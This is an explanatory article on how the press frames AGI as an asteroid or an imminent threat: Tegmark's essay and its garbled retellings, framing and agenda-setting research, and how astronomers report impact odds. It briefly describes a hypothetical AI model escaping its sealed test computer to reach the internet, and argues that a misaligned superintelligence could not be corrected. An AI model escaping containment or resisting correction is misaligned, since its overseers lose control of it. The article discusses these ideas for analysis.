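# Media Reporting of AGI as an Asteroid or an Imminent Threat, and Its Effect on Public Opinion

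## What does it mean to report AGI as an asteroid or as an imminent threat?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual tasks a human can. Since 2023 some journalists, and some of the researchers they quote, have presented it as a danger to everyone alive. Some liken it to an asteroid on course for Earth, as the physicist Max Tegmark did in a 2023 essay. Others present the threat as imminent by reporting that AGI, or a disaster it causes, will come within a few years.

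The two messages are easy to confuse. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Alarmed coverage followed. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, wrote that anyone reading the headlines could be forgiven for thinking AI was about to wipe out the species, an impression Franzen thinks is wrong. People often treat three questions as one, though their answers can differ: whether the danger is real, whether the reporting describes it accurately, and whether the reporting changes anyone's mind.

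### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

Researchers and companies use "AGI" to mean different things. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires a system to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts the tests psychologists use on people to measure ten abilities, from reading to long-term memory, each worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Both models are old now, but their results show that a system can write very well and still fall far short of a definition that requires a broad range of abilities. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI more loosely as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do." *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that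 a definition limited to human cognitive abilities is not general at all.

The same system can count as AGI under one such definition and not under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks against five families of definition. The claim passed under the family based on task performance and failed under three others. The result for the fifth, which is based on whether AI replaces paid workers, was indeterminate without labour data. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the tally is one person's judgement, but it is much harder to dispute that the definitions are incompatible.

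The definition of AGI matters whenever somebody announces that AGI is here. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI and means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual task. Its definition varies too. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition against a rush to build it, describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the Future of Life Institute's press release for the same campaign, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses "most" instead. Many people now cause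 more confusion by saying AGI when they mean superintelligence. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, explains that generality and level of ability are separate scales. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, were general but barely articulate. So a reader who sees "AGI by 2028" cannot tell whether the writer expects a machine about as able as a good colleague or one far more able than any person.

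An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and also applies it to disasters that leave survivors locked in a dystopia.

Mandel sets out most of the steps in the argument that superintelligence could cause extinction. An AI that matched the best humans would already think faster than they do. It could probably read and rewrite its own code, and each improved version could make the next improvement, so its ability would soon far exceed ours. If its goals then differed from human goals, people would be unable to correct it, and nobody yet has a reliable way to keep the goals aligned. The machine could kill people without hating them. In the stock example, which appears in Hindustan Times' *How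 Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible turns all matter on Earth into paper clips, including people. The main reason for doubt is that nobody can check this sequence against experience. Mandel notes that there are no similar past cases from which to work out a probability, and that both sides rely on loose analogies. In the Bulgarian outlet Vesti.bg's *Наистина ли изкуственият интелект ще убие всички ни?*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, puts the objection more sharply, arguing that a scientific claim must be possible to prove false.

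### Frames and agendas

Writers frame an issue by selecting and emphasising parts of it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that they can use a frame to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement and propose a remedy. His example was American coverage of foreign news during the cold war, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral judgement and US support for the other side as the remedy.

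Suppose an AI company called Harrow reports that its newest model got out of a sealed test computer and had internet access for eleven minutes before engineers cut it off. Three newspapers run the story.

| | As an asteroid | As an arms race | As a product-safety problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | "The asteroid is in sight: AI breaks out of its lab" | "Escaped AI shows Harrow has pulled ahead of China" | "Harrow tested new AI behind a faulty lock" |
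| Problem | Humanity may not survive what is coming | A rival country may get there first | A company's containment failed |
| Cause | The technology itself, which is already on its way | Foreign competitors, and hesitation at home | Poor engineering and thin inspection |
| Judgement | Anyone who ignores the warning is reckless | Slowing down is irresponsible | Harrow was careless |
| Remedy | All countries act together to stop or divert it | Spend more and build faster | Fines, inspections, a fix before release |

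All three papers could report the eleven minutes accurately and still differ, mostly in what each leaves out. Entman thought omissions could guide an audience as much as inclusions. The asteroid headline does not name Harrow, and an asteroid has no manufacturer, so a reader may not think to ask who built the system. The product-safety headline identifies a culprit but does not suggest that anyone fears extinction. The arms-race headline presents an accident as good news. Few real headlines do all four jobs, and readers supply the missing parts from what they already believe.

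Wording alone can have a large effect. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving none. 72% chose the certain option, but only 22% of another group chose it when the researchers described it as 400 deaths.

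Framing concerns how people understand an issue. Agenda-setting is the idea that news coverage affects which issues they consider important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about." McCombs and Shaw, in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested this during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues. Over the same weeks, they sorted the political coverage in the nine newspapers, magazines and news broadcasts that served the town by issue. The correlation between the emphasis major stories gave the issues and the emphasis voters gave them was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

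McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that this did not prove their case, since they had compared voters as a group with the media as a group and had not followed individual readers. They thought it unlikely that the outlets were copying the voters, because five of the nine were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill. But the press and voters may both have been reacting to the same war and unrest. Later work extended the theory from which issues people think about to which features of an issue they notice, and Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, accept that this brings it close to framing.

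The Chapel Hill interviewers measured salience, which is how high an issue ranks among the problems people think are important. (Entman uses the same word for the prominence of a detail in a text.) Salience is easy to confuse with worry. The interviewers asked people to name the two or three main things government should concentrate on, without giving them a list. A pollster who asks "How worried are you about AI?" has already brought up AI. Someone can honestly answer "very" to that question and still not mention AI in response to an open one.

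### A comparison, a ranking and a date

Alarming reports about AGI tend to mix three claims: a comparison ("like an asteroid"), a ranking ("as serious as nuclear war") and a date ("by 2028"). Any of them can be true while the other two are false.

A superintelligence might well resemble an asteroid in that it would be indifferent to people and would take years to prepare for. But it might also be a century away and less likely to kill us than nuclear war.

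A report can also rank AI above other dangers without implying that catastrophe is likely or imminent. Mandel summarises a 2023 study in which forecasters with strong track records gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and 0.074% for extinction from nuclear technologies. By those estimates, AI is about five times as likely as nuclear technologies to cause extinction, but there is still a better than 99% chance that it won't do so this century. The estimates don't imply anything about the risk by 2028, or about whether AI is comparable to an asteroid. Rankings can also be ambiguous, because "as serious as" can refer to the odds, the damage or the priority a danger deserves. The one-sentence 2023 statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war was about priority and gave no odds.

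Hassabis said in the autumn of 2026 that AGI could come in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*; in December 2025 he had said five to ten years. If he is right, there will then be a machine that can do roughly any cognitive task a human can, but it may be perfectly controllable, in which case neither the asteroid nor the nuclear comparison applies. He has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a reason to judge the forecast separately from the tone.

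Reports give dates for both AGI and a catastrophe, but the two are different. Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, relays the view of people in the industry that AI could exterminate humanity "within the decade." That phrase is ambiguous. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade, about four years away, whereas Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, gave odds of over 10% for the next ten years.

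The word "existential" describes how much would be lost, not when, but many readers take it to mean "soon" as well, which adds to the confusion. Mandel points out that in five or six billion years the Sun will swell into a red giant and envelop the Earth. Unless some intelligent species intervenes, that threat is existential and close to certain, but it is far from imminent. In 2023, critics of extinction talk objected that it was about the far future. *Nature*'s editors, whom *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises, told readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

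People who are certain of the danger can be vague about the timing. Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) says bluntly that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. Yet the institute's staff would not rule out such AI arriving in the next year or two, and would be only "moderately surprised" if it took two decades. It is also a mistake to treat a denial of imminence as a denial of the risk. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one contributor to *MIT Technology Review* sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone with present-day capabilities. That view could be entirely correct without affecting the argument about long-run risk.

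### What would show that a frame shapes opinion?

Counting asteroid headlines shows what journalists wrote, but not what readers took from them. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on the audience. Evidence of an effect has to come from experiments, polls repeated over time, or what people and governments do.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages: a summary of the case for worry by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning by Bill Joy that is mostly about other technologies, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *Wired* news story that mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. The *Wired* story is the baseline. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups larger than chance would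 produce must come from the reading.

Of the three designs, only the experiment isolates a cause, but it has limitations. Researchers usually measure responses soon after a single exposure, and participants may guess what answer the researchers want and give it, which psychologists call a demand effect. The passages also tend to differ in several ways at once, whereas Kahneman and Tversky held the facts fixed and changed only the description. A reader who changes their mind after an article comparing AI to an asteroid may be responding to the comparison or to the news that some experts expect extinction. Experiments on individuals also can't show what happens inside institutions. Hoes and Gilardi found that stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about the harms AI already causes. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026)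 notes, this is evidence against the idea that such stories distract individual readers, but it doesn't show whether they divert funding or regulators' attention.

Repeated polls can show that opinion moved outside the laboratory, by how much and for how long, but they are weak evidence of why. Mandel reports that on the forecasting site Metaculus the median probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose from 60% in November 2022 to 92% in July 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the start of that period. Millions of people tried it, coverage multiplied and researchers issued public warnings, all within months of each other, so we can't tell from the forecasts alone which of these caused the rise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes the same point about the charge that extinction talk drove AI hype and investment, arguing that a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT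 caused the investment, and the investment caused the worry. Researchers can do somewhat better by checking the time lag between coverage and opinion, a standard step in the agenda-setting method that AURA Lab's *Agenda setting theory* outlines. This can rule out coverage as the cause when opinion moves first, but it can't confirm coverage as the cause when coverage moves first, since newsrooms may just react faster than the public to the same event.

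Behaviour and policy are the hardest evidence to fake, because giving money, changing a vote or passing a law takes more commitment than ticking "very concerned" on a survey. They are also the furthest removed from any particular article. Laws have many causes, including lobbying, accidents and rivalry between states. Legislators also read the news themselves, so alarmed coverage could change policy without changing public opinion. Inaction after a warning does not show that people ignored it, since they may have believed it but seen nothing they could do.

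## Where did the asteroid comparison come from, and how did the press spread it?

Years before Tegmark compared AI to an asteroid, he and three other scientists compared it to an alien civilisation on its way to Earth. Tegmark, his fellow physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell made the comparison in a *Huffington Post* article responding to *Transcendence*, a new film about a rogue AI (Hawking, Tegmark and colleagues, 2014). They imagined aliens sending a text message that read "We'll arrive in a few decades." Humanity would probably not reply "OK, call us when you get here," they wrote, but it was doing more or less that with AI. *The Independent* also ran the article, under the title *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*.

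They complained about a lack of preparation, writing that little serious research on the risks was going on outside a few non-profit institutes. They thought AI might be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, so they didn't assume the alien visitors in their comparison would be hostile. Hawking was gloomier about real aliens. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, recalls Hawking's 2010 warning that a more advanced civilisation would probably destroy us.

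Some of the coverage was cruder than the article. TechRadar ran the headline *Stephen Hawking warns of a future where Siri is in control*, although the four scientists had mentioned Siri only in passing, as a minor symptom of an arms race in computing.

### Overpopulation on Mars and the asteroid of 2069

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, came up with the best-known rival comparison, which likens the threat of evil AI to overpopulation on Mars. He made it in an interview with the news site Fusion, which Robohub (2015) shared on 27 February 2015, although people usually date it to 2016. In the full text, which Splinter hosts as *The case against killer robots*, Ng says either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he doesn't work on preventing AI from turning evil because he sees no productive way to do so now, and he is more worried about jobs.

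Reports differ on Ng's wording. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (Montgomery, 2023) quotes another 2015 version, which mentions both killer robots and AI turning evil. Higginbotham, who wrote *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (2016), heard Ng tell a San Francisco conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." Tegmark's 2023 essay, citing an AllTechAsia report of 1 March 2016, instead has "worrying about AI today." Ng may have said that too, but on its own it makes him sound unconcerned about AI in general. But at the San Francisco conference he predicted that AI would replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested that the government pay people to study.

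Russell used an asteroid comparison to answer Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article adapted from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, people would start an emergency project at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know in advance how much time it would need.

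Russell also thought Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars was a bad analogy. Worrying about overpopulation there sounds silly partly because nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. Russell instead compared AI development to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

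Russell's asteroid is certain to hit but fifty years away, so the example makes a point about lead time and doesn't address how likely or how close an AI disaster is. Russell also kept using his comparison to aliens. According to Time's profile of him, the aliens in the book email humanity to say they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and they receive an out-of-office reply.

### Tegmark's essay

Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, added a probability to the asteroid comparison. *TIME* published the essay as an opinion piece on 25 April 2023, a month after the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful AI models. The essay opens with a thought experiment in which astronomers discover a large asteroid heading towards Earth, and half of them give it at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction.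 Tegmark writes that you might expect humanity to rush to deflect it, because people have long considered this threat at scientific conferences and in Hollywood films.

Tegmark then repeats the passage almost word for word with AI in place of the asteroid. He writes that half of AI researchers in a 2022 survey gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, and that the most influential responses have been "denial, mockery, and resignation." He argues that equal odds deserve equal effort, which doesn't depend on disaster being probable. The astronomers could all think there was a 90% chance of survival and still want the mission to launch.

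He took the title and much of the humour from *Don't Look Up*, a satire released in late 2021. In The New Republic's *Adam McKay Is Tired of Our Climate-Politics Garbage Fire*, the film's director, Adam McKay, recalls commiserating with the journalist David Sirota about how little the mainstream media covered climate change. Sirota remarked offhandedly that it was as if an asteroid were about to destroy all life and no one cared. McKay turned this into a film about two astronomers who can't get anyone to take them seriously.

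The object in the film is a comet, 9 kilometres wide and six months from impact, according to Slate's *If a Humanity-Ending Asteroid Heads Our Way, Will Anyone Believe Scientists?* (2021), though the headline uses the word "asteroid". Tegmark also calls it an asteroid. He tells his readers that the film is about climate change, but he thinks it works even better as a parody of the reaction to AI.

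Tegmark spends most of the essay listing thirteen replies to the danger, worded as if people were talking about the asteroid. Climate writers have used the same device. Skeptical Science, a website about climate denial, has a satire in which Donald Trump tweets that China invented the idea of an asteroid to hurt American manufacturing.

| Reply | The view it stands for | Tegmark's answer |
|---|---|---|
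| "There is no asteroid" | AGI is impossible, because only brains can have human-level intelligence | Intelligence is information processing, which silicon can do as well as carbon |
| "It won't hit us for a long time" | AGI is decades away or more, as Ng thought | The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has cut his estimate from 20–50 years to 20 or less |
| "Mentioning the asteroid distracts from more pressing problems" | Talk of extinction draws attention away from bias, job loss and other harms | Those harms deserve more attention too, but none will matter if everyone is dead |
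| "The asteroid will stop before hitting us" | AI will reach human level and stay there | An AGI could design a better AI, which could design a better one still |
| "The asteroid will almost stop" | Today's language models can't improve themselves quickly | An AGI could invent a different and better design |
| "We'll be fine even if the asteroid hits us" | A superintelligence would be kind, or would just be a tool | It needs only competence and different goals: people wiped out the West African black rhino without hating it |
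| "We've already taken all necessary precautions" | The industry can regulate itself | Companies taught AI to code, connected it to the internet, let outside programmers build on it and started a race |
| "Don't deflect the asteroid, because it's valuable" | The benefits are too great to give up | They are real, but only if the AI's goals match ours |
| "Let's make the asteroid hit the U.S. first" | A pause would let China win | Six months wouldn't decide the race, and an uncontrolled AI would be the only winner |
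| "Don't talk about the asteroid" | Companies fear regulation, and researchers fear losing funds | A broad conversation is the first step towards deflecting it |
| "We deserve getting hit by an asteroid" | Humanity had it coming | Misanthropes have no right to doom everyone else |
| "Asteroids are the natural next stage of cosmic life" | Machines would be worthy successors to humanity | A superintelligence we stumbled into would probably have no consciousness or compassion |
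| "It's inevitable, so let's not try to avoid it" | Nobody can stop the technology | There is still time to slow down, and not trying guarantees failure |

The argument depends heavily on the runaway self-improvement that Mandel describes. Tegmark takes the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who called it an "intelligence explosion." He adds that human research teams take years to double a technology's power, whereas machines working without people might take weeks or hours. Some people doubt that language models could improve themselves so fast, but Tegmark replies that an AGI needn't keep that design. He argues that better designs must exist because Einstein's brain outperformed GPT-4 at physics after far less training, using 12 watts. This is a good argument that better designs are possible, but a weaker one that an AGI would find them within weeks.

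The list also groups very different people together. Someone who thinks a six-month pause would achieve nothing may accept everything Tegmark says about the danger and disagree only about the remedy. Researchers who expect AGI to take decades are making a forecast, which may be wrong but isn't absurd. The claim that such warnings are a distraction is empirical, and Hoes and Gilardi later tested it. In the film, the people who dismiss the comet are fools or cynics. Tegmark gives these critics similar roles, so disagreement with him looks like denial to readers who accept that there is an asteroid.

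Tegmark wanted more coverage, just as McKay and Sirota had. He complained that, with rare exceptions, the mainstream media avoided superintelligence and preferred to discuss jobs and bias. By the end of the essay, he had replaced the asteroid with a cliff that humanity is racing towards, which fits better with his advice to slow down and change course.

Some readers already concerned about AI risk saw the essay as good publicity. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Max Tegmark's new Time article*, recommended sending it to newcomers. The post shortened the message to one sentence that kept the odds, "An asteroid with a 10% risk of killing humanity is bad," and suggested that critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun would struggle to find an equally good comparison.

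### What the retellings left out

The news reports were less careful. *MIT professor compares AI to a large asteroid moving toward Earth* (D'Cruze, 2023) covered the essay in India's *Business Today* the next day, under the subheading "The AI Asteroid is Coming." Tegmark did call his imaginary asteroid "inbound," so the headline has a basis in the essay. But D'Cruze left out the astronomers and their odds, so readers can't tell that the thought experiment was about a 10% chance. The article does cite the survey of AI researchers accurately further down.

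In the film, as Tegmark describes it, scientists have a workable way to deflect the asteroid, but nobody adopts it. D'Cruze's worst mistake was to write that the same was true of AI, and that many scientists have a workable plan to make it safer. Tegmark had written the opposite: "So far, we've failed to develop a trustworthy plan." Readers of *Business Today* could conclude that governments only have to listen to the experts, when Tegmark was asking for more time because the experts don't yet know what to do.

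The Indian edition of the International Business Times repeats the mistake, crediting many AI experts with "wise plans." Some of its sentences are nearly identical to D'Cruze's, and both reports describe the film's scientists in the same fourteen words. This suggests that one writer worked from the other's report or that both used a third. If so, the mistake spread because nobody checked it against the essay.

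The report distorted the survey even more. It changed "Half of AI researchers give at least a 10% chance" to several experts who "warned that there is a 10 percent chance." This leaves out the half who gave lower odds, reduces a range of estimates to one figure, and presents questionnaire answers as warnings. The report also opens by calling unaligned superintelligence "as deadly as" an approaching asteroid, although Tegmark was comparing how people respond to two dangers that experts rate about equally. It then adds Hawking's old remark to the BBC that full AI could end the human race, so it cites two famous physicists but includes hardly any of the argument.

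Harrison Dupré's report for the technology site Futurism, *MIT Professor Compares Ignoring AGI to "Don't Look Up"*, was much better. Its headline is more accurate, because Tegmark's comparison with the film was about ignoring the threat. Harrison Dupré quoted the survey claim in full and explained that the film is about climate change. She also said that many experts think AGI is far off or will never arrive, and that a Microsoft paper Tegmark cited as evidence of progress had not been peer reviewed. But the astronomers are missing from her report too, and she often writes "AGI" where Tegmark wrote "unaligned superintelligence." AGI requires less capability than superintelligence, and the term drops the condition that the AI's goals conflict with ours.

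Some of the imprecision came from Tegmark, who gave only a link and didn't name the survey or the group that ran it. So it's not surprising that none of the three reports named them either.

Reports on the pause letter also left out conditions. D'Cruze described it as a petition to stop companies developing any version of AI "faster than GPT-4," without mentioning that the pause was for six months. A *TIME* interview with Tegmark published that September initially described the letter as a call to pause all AI development and put the number of signatories at 3,000. The magazine later corrected the interview to say that the letter called for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and that more than 30,000 people had signed it.

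### Later uses, friendly and hostile

In that interview, Tegmark said the film *Don't Look Up* best represents where we are and where we're headed, "if the asteroid represents superintelligence." Other writers have used asteroids to make different points.

ITPro's *Why risk analysts think AI now poses a serious threat*, also from 2023, opens with a real asteroid. The previous September, NASA had deliberately crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small body 11 million kilometres away, and changed its course. The feature presents asteroids as a danger that people are learning to deal with, and raises the question of whether AI is worse. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next century, against 6% for all other risks combined. The headline refers to "risk analysts" in the plural, but both figures are Ord's. They rank the risks but are not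 evidence that AI resembles an asteroid.

In an opinion piece of 23 February 2024, the economist Edoardo Campanella used the comparison to argue that the danger is possible. He wrote that an intelligence able to marginalise humanity is, "like a future asteroid strike," as plausible as human evolution (Campanella, 2024). He admitted that people have made overconfident predictions about AI since the field began. Taken literally, his comparison isn't alarming in the short term. Slate's astrophysicist calls planet-killing impacts inevitable over hundreds of millions of years, but thinks we are probably safe for centuries.

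By 2025, writers also used the asteroid comparison to show how uncertain the AI risk is. In October of that year, the New York Times opinion piece *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* contrasted astrophysicists, who agree on the risk of an asteroid strike, with AI experts, who still had no consensus after a decade of debate. Unlike headlines about an approaching asteroid, Tegmark's thought experiment allows for disagreement, because it assumed that astronomers were divided.

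Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) uses the comparison to criticize people who do take the danger seriously. In June 2026, AI developers proposed a way to enforce and monitor an optional slowdown in case AI began rewriting its own code beyond human oversight. The essay likens the proposal to a wail from a committee room as the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hurtles towards Mexico. Its objection is that the remedy was far too weak for the danger the developers had warned about.

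The film's comparison has also appeared in South Korean media. In 2026 a commentator for the broadcaster SBS described that year's SBS D Forum, the broadcaster's own conference, as full of warnings that AI is the comet heading for Earth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wants an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence, gave the keynote. The commentator summarised the film's plot correctly, including the fact that the object is a comet, and doubted that the United States and China would ever agree to slow down. But many of the speakers took comfort from the growing concern about AI, which the commentator called a sign that people were at least looking up.

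Warnings and alarming odds have also spread without the asteroid comparison. The headline of Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, another 2026 report, quotes Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying "Superintelligence Is Arriving", which sounds much like the alien message of 2014. The headline doesn't mention that Wang also urged the industry to rethink the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, which appears further down in the report. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic that September, after Coxon's resignation, when millions of people learned that leading researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher.

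Other writers compare AI to a man-made disaster instead of an asteroid. Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, calls Hiroshima the most obvious historical analogy, and fears that even a disaster on that scale wouldn't unite humanity against "the danger we have ourselves created."

The link with climate change may also put some people off. The commentator Andrew Doyle thinks it would be too easy to disregard the AI researchers' warnings, but he expects many people to do so because they are tired of climate alarm. He cites an ecology professor who predicted that no humans would be left on Earth by 2026. Doyle offers no evidence of how many people react this way, but a comparison borrowed from a climate satire is unlikely to persuade those who do.

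Sirota, whose remark gave McKay the idea for *Don't Look Up*, interviewed Tegmark about AI on his podcast, Lever Time, after the pause letter. In 2026 Shapira, who sees himself as one of the film's astronomers, interviewed Sirota for *I Challenged DON'T LOOK UP's Screenwriter to Look Up At AGI*. Sirota agreed that the warnings about superintelligence should be "front of mind," but when Shapira asked for his odds of catastrophe, he answered, "I ultimately am not a doomer." He said he feels as if he is living inside his own film when he watches the Trump administration try to block regulation of AI.

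## How far does AI risk resemble an asteroid threat?

Tegmark invented the asteroid in his essay and its odds of hitting the Earth. Real astronomers calculate such odds, and one bad false alarm taught them a lot about how to report them to the public. Their methods give a standard for judging the comparison with AI.

### How astronomers calculate the chance of an impact

A newly discovered asteroid looks like a point of light moving against the stars through a telescope. Observatories report its position to the Minor Planet Center, and specialists look for orbits that fit all the reports. No measurement is exact, so many slightly different orbits fit. For any future date, these orbits give a range of possible positions that may stretch a long way through space. The impact probability is roughly the share of these orbits that hit the Earth.

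Suppose that on the day of a close approach the asteroid could be anywhere along a line a million kilometres long, with every point equally likely. The Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so if it sits on the line, the chance of an impact is about 1.3%. A few more nights of observations shorten the line to 400,000 kilometres. If the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.2%, although the asteroid hasn't changed course. After another week of observations the line has shrunk to 150,000 kilometres and no longer touches the Earth, so the chance drops to zero.

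Real cases are messier, but the probability often rises and then suddenly falls. In a blog post, the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) said a rising probability is expected, because as the region shrinks, the Earth takes up a larger share of it. Newspaper readers who see 1%, then 2%, then 3% could easily think the asteroid is swerving towards them. Richard Moissl, who heads ESA's planetary defence office, explained in a CBS News report that the probability goes up even though nothing has really changed.

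### The false alarm of 1998

On 11 March 1998 the Minor Planet Center told asteroid astronomers that 1997 XF11, an object nearly a kilometre wide, might hit the Earth in 2028. The centre wanted them to observe it further, but the news got out. According to *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects* (2018), a history by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, most media outlets didn't know how to interpret the message and wrongly emphasised the prospect that the Earth was doomed.

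The centre had said that a collision was unlikely but "not entirely out of the question," although nobody had calculated the probability. NASA's *1997XF11 and Its Possible Hazard to the Earth* (1998), which ten specialists signed that June, calls the centre's wording "largely subjective." When scientists at JPL made the first formal calculation, they realised within an hour that the probability was essentially zero. Colleagues then found the asteroid on photographs from 1990, which allowed a much more precise calculation of its orbit. On 12 March, JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) announced that the asteroid would pass about 960,000 kilometres away.

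The correction was confusing too. *Asteroid Far-Miss Moves Astronomers to Rethink System*, from the US National Association of Science Writers, describes someone who learned about JPL's result from reporters during a day of television interviews.

In *1997 XF11*, Marsden (1999) defended the announcement, which had come from the centre he directed. He argued that it was meant to get more observations, and that the public and many astronomers had missed this. He also argued that astronomers found the old photographs quickly because the centre had published the asteroid's 1990 positions. The appeal did work, but the ten specialists wrote that a few weeks of observations would already have ruled out an impact, "had anyone done the calculations." Paul Chodas, one of the JPL scientists who did the calculations, later said the episode showed the importance of peer review before such public statements.

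### A scale for the public

In 1999 the International Astronomical Union adopted the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and exists mainly to help astronomers explain hazards to the public. NASA's *Torino Scale* explains that the rating combines the likelihood of an impact with the damage it would do, but not how much time is left. Level 1 is a routine discovery. Level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could destroy a local area. Levels 5 to 7 are for serious but uncertain threats, and levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions.

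Astronomers have since had to reword the scale. It used to describe levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern," which tended to scare people, according to Science News Explores' *Killers from Outer Space* (2005). Those levels now merit "attention by astronomers." Richard Binzel, who invented the scale, also wanted the new version to emphasise that further tracking will almost always bring an object down to level 0 (Rayl, 2005).

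### Asteroid 2024 YR4

The scale got its biggest test in twenty years in early 2025. A telescope in Chile had discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, two days after the asteroid's closest approach to the Earth. Borzych (2025), in *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*, reviewed the episode for NASA. His account and NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) give these figures:

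| Date | Chance of an impact on 22 December 2032 |
|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | About 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 28 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| Late February | 0.004% |

The peak of 3.1% was the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. ESA, which uses its own methods, calculated 2.8%, and a third centre, in Italy, 2.3%. *Latest NASA Observations Make Asteroid 2024 YR4 The Most Dangerous* (Felton, 2025) reported the record on the science site IFLScience on 19 February, the day the odds halved. By 25 February, ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) gave a probability of 0.001% and a Torino level of 0, down from 3.

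The specialists had expected the rise. In January, Davide Farnocchia of JPL told NASA that the probability would likely reach 1%. Chodas thought it might go as high as 4 or 5% "before (hopefully) dropping to zero."

Astronomers also had rules for what to do. When the probability of an impact passed 1%, an international network of astronomers notified the United Nations, its first such notice outside an exercise. ESA advised its European partners to stick to known facts, avoid speculation and point out that a 1% chance of an impact is also a 99% chance of a miss. Lindley Johnson, NASA's former planetary defence officer, asked other organisations not to publish maps of where the asteroid might land, because the maps would contain large errors and the probability would probably soon fall. Journalists still produced more than 75 news reports, but they could cite a probability that experts updated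 in public, and within a week of its peak they could report that the danger had passed.

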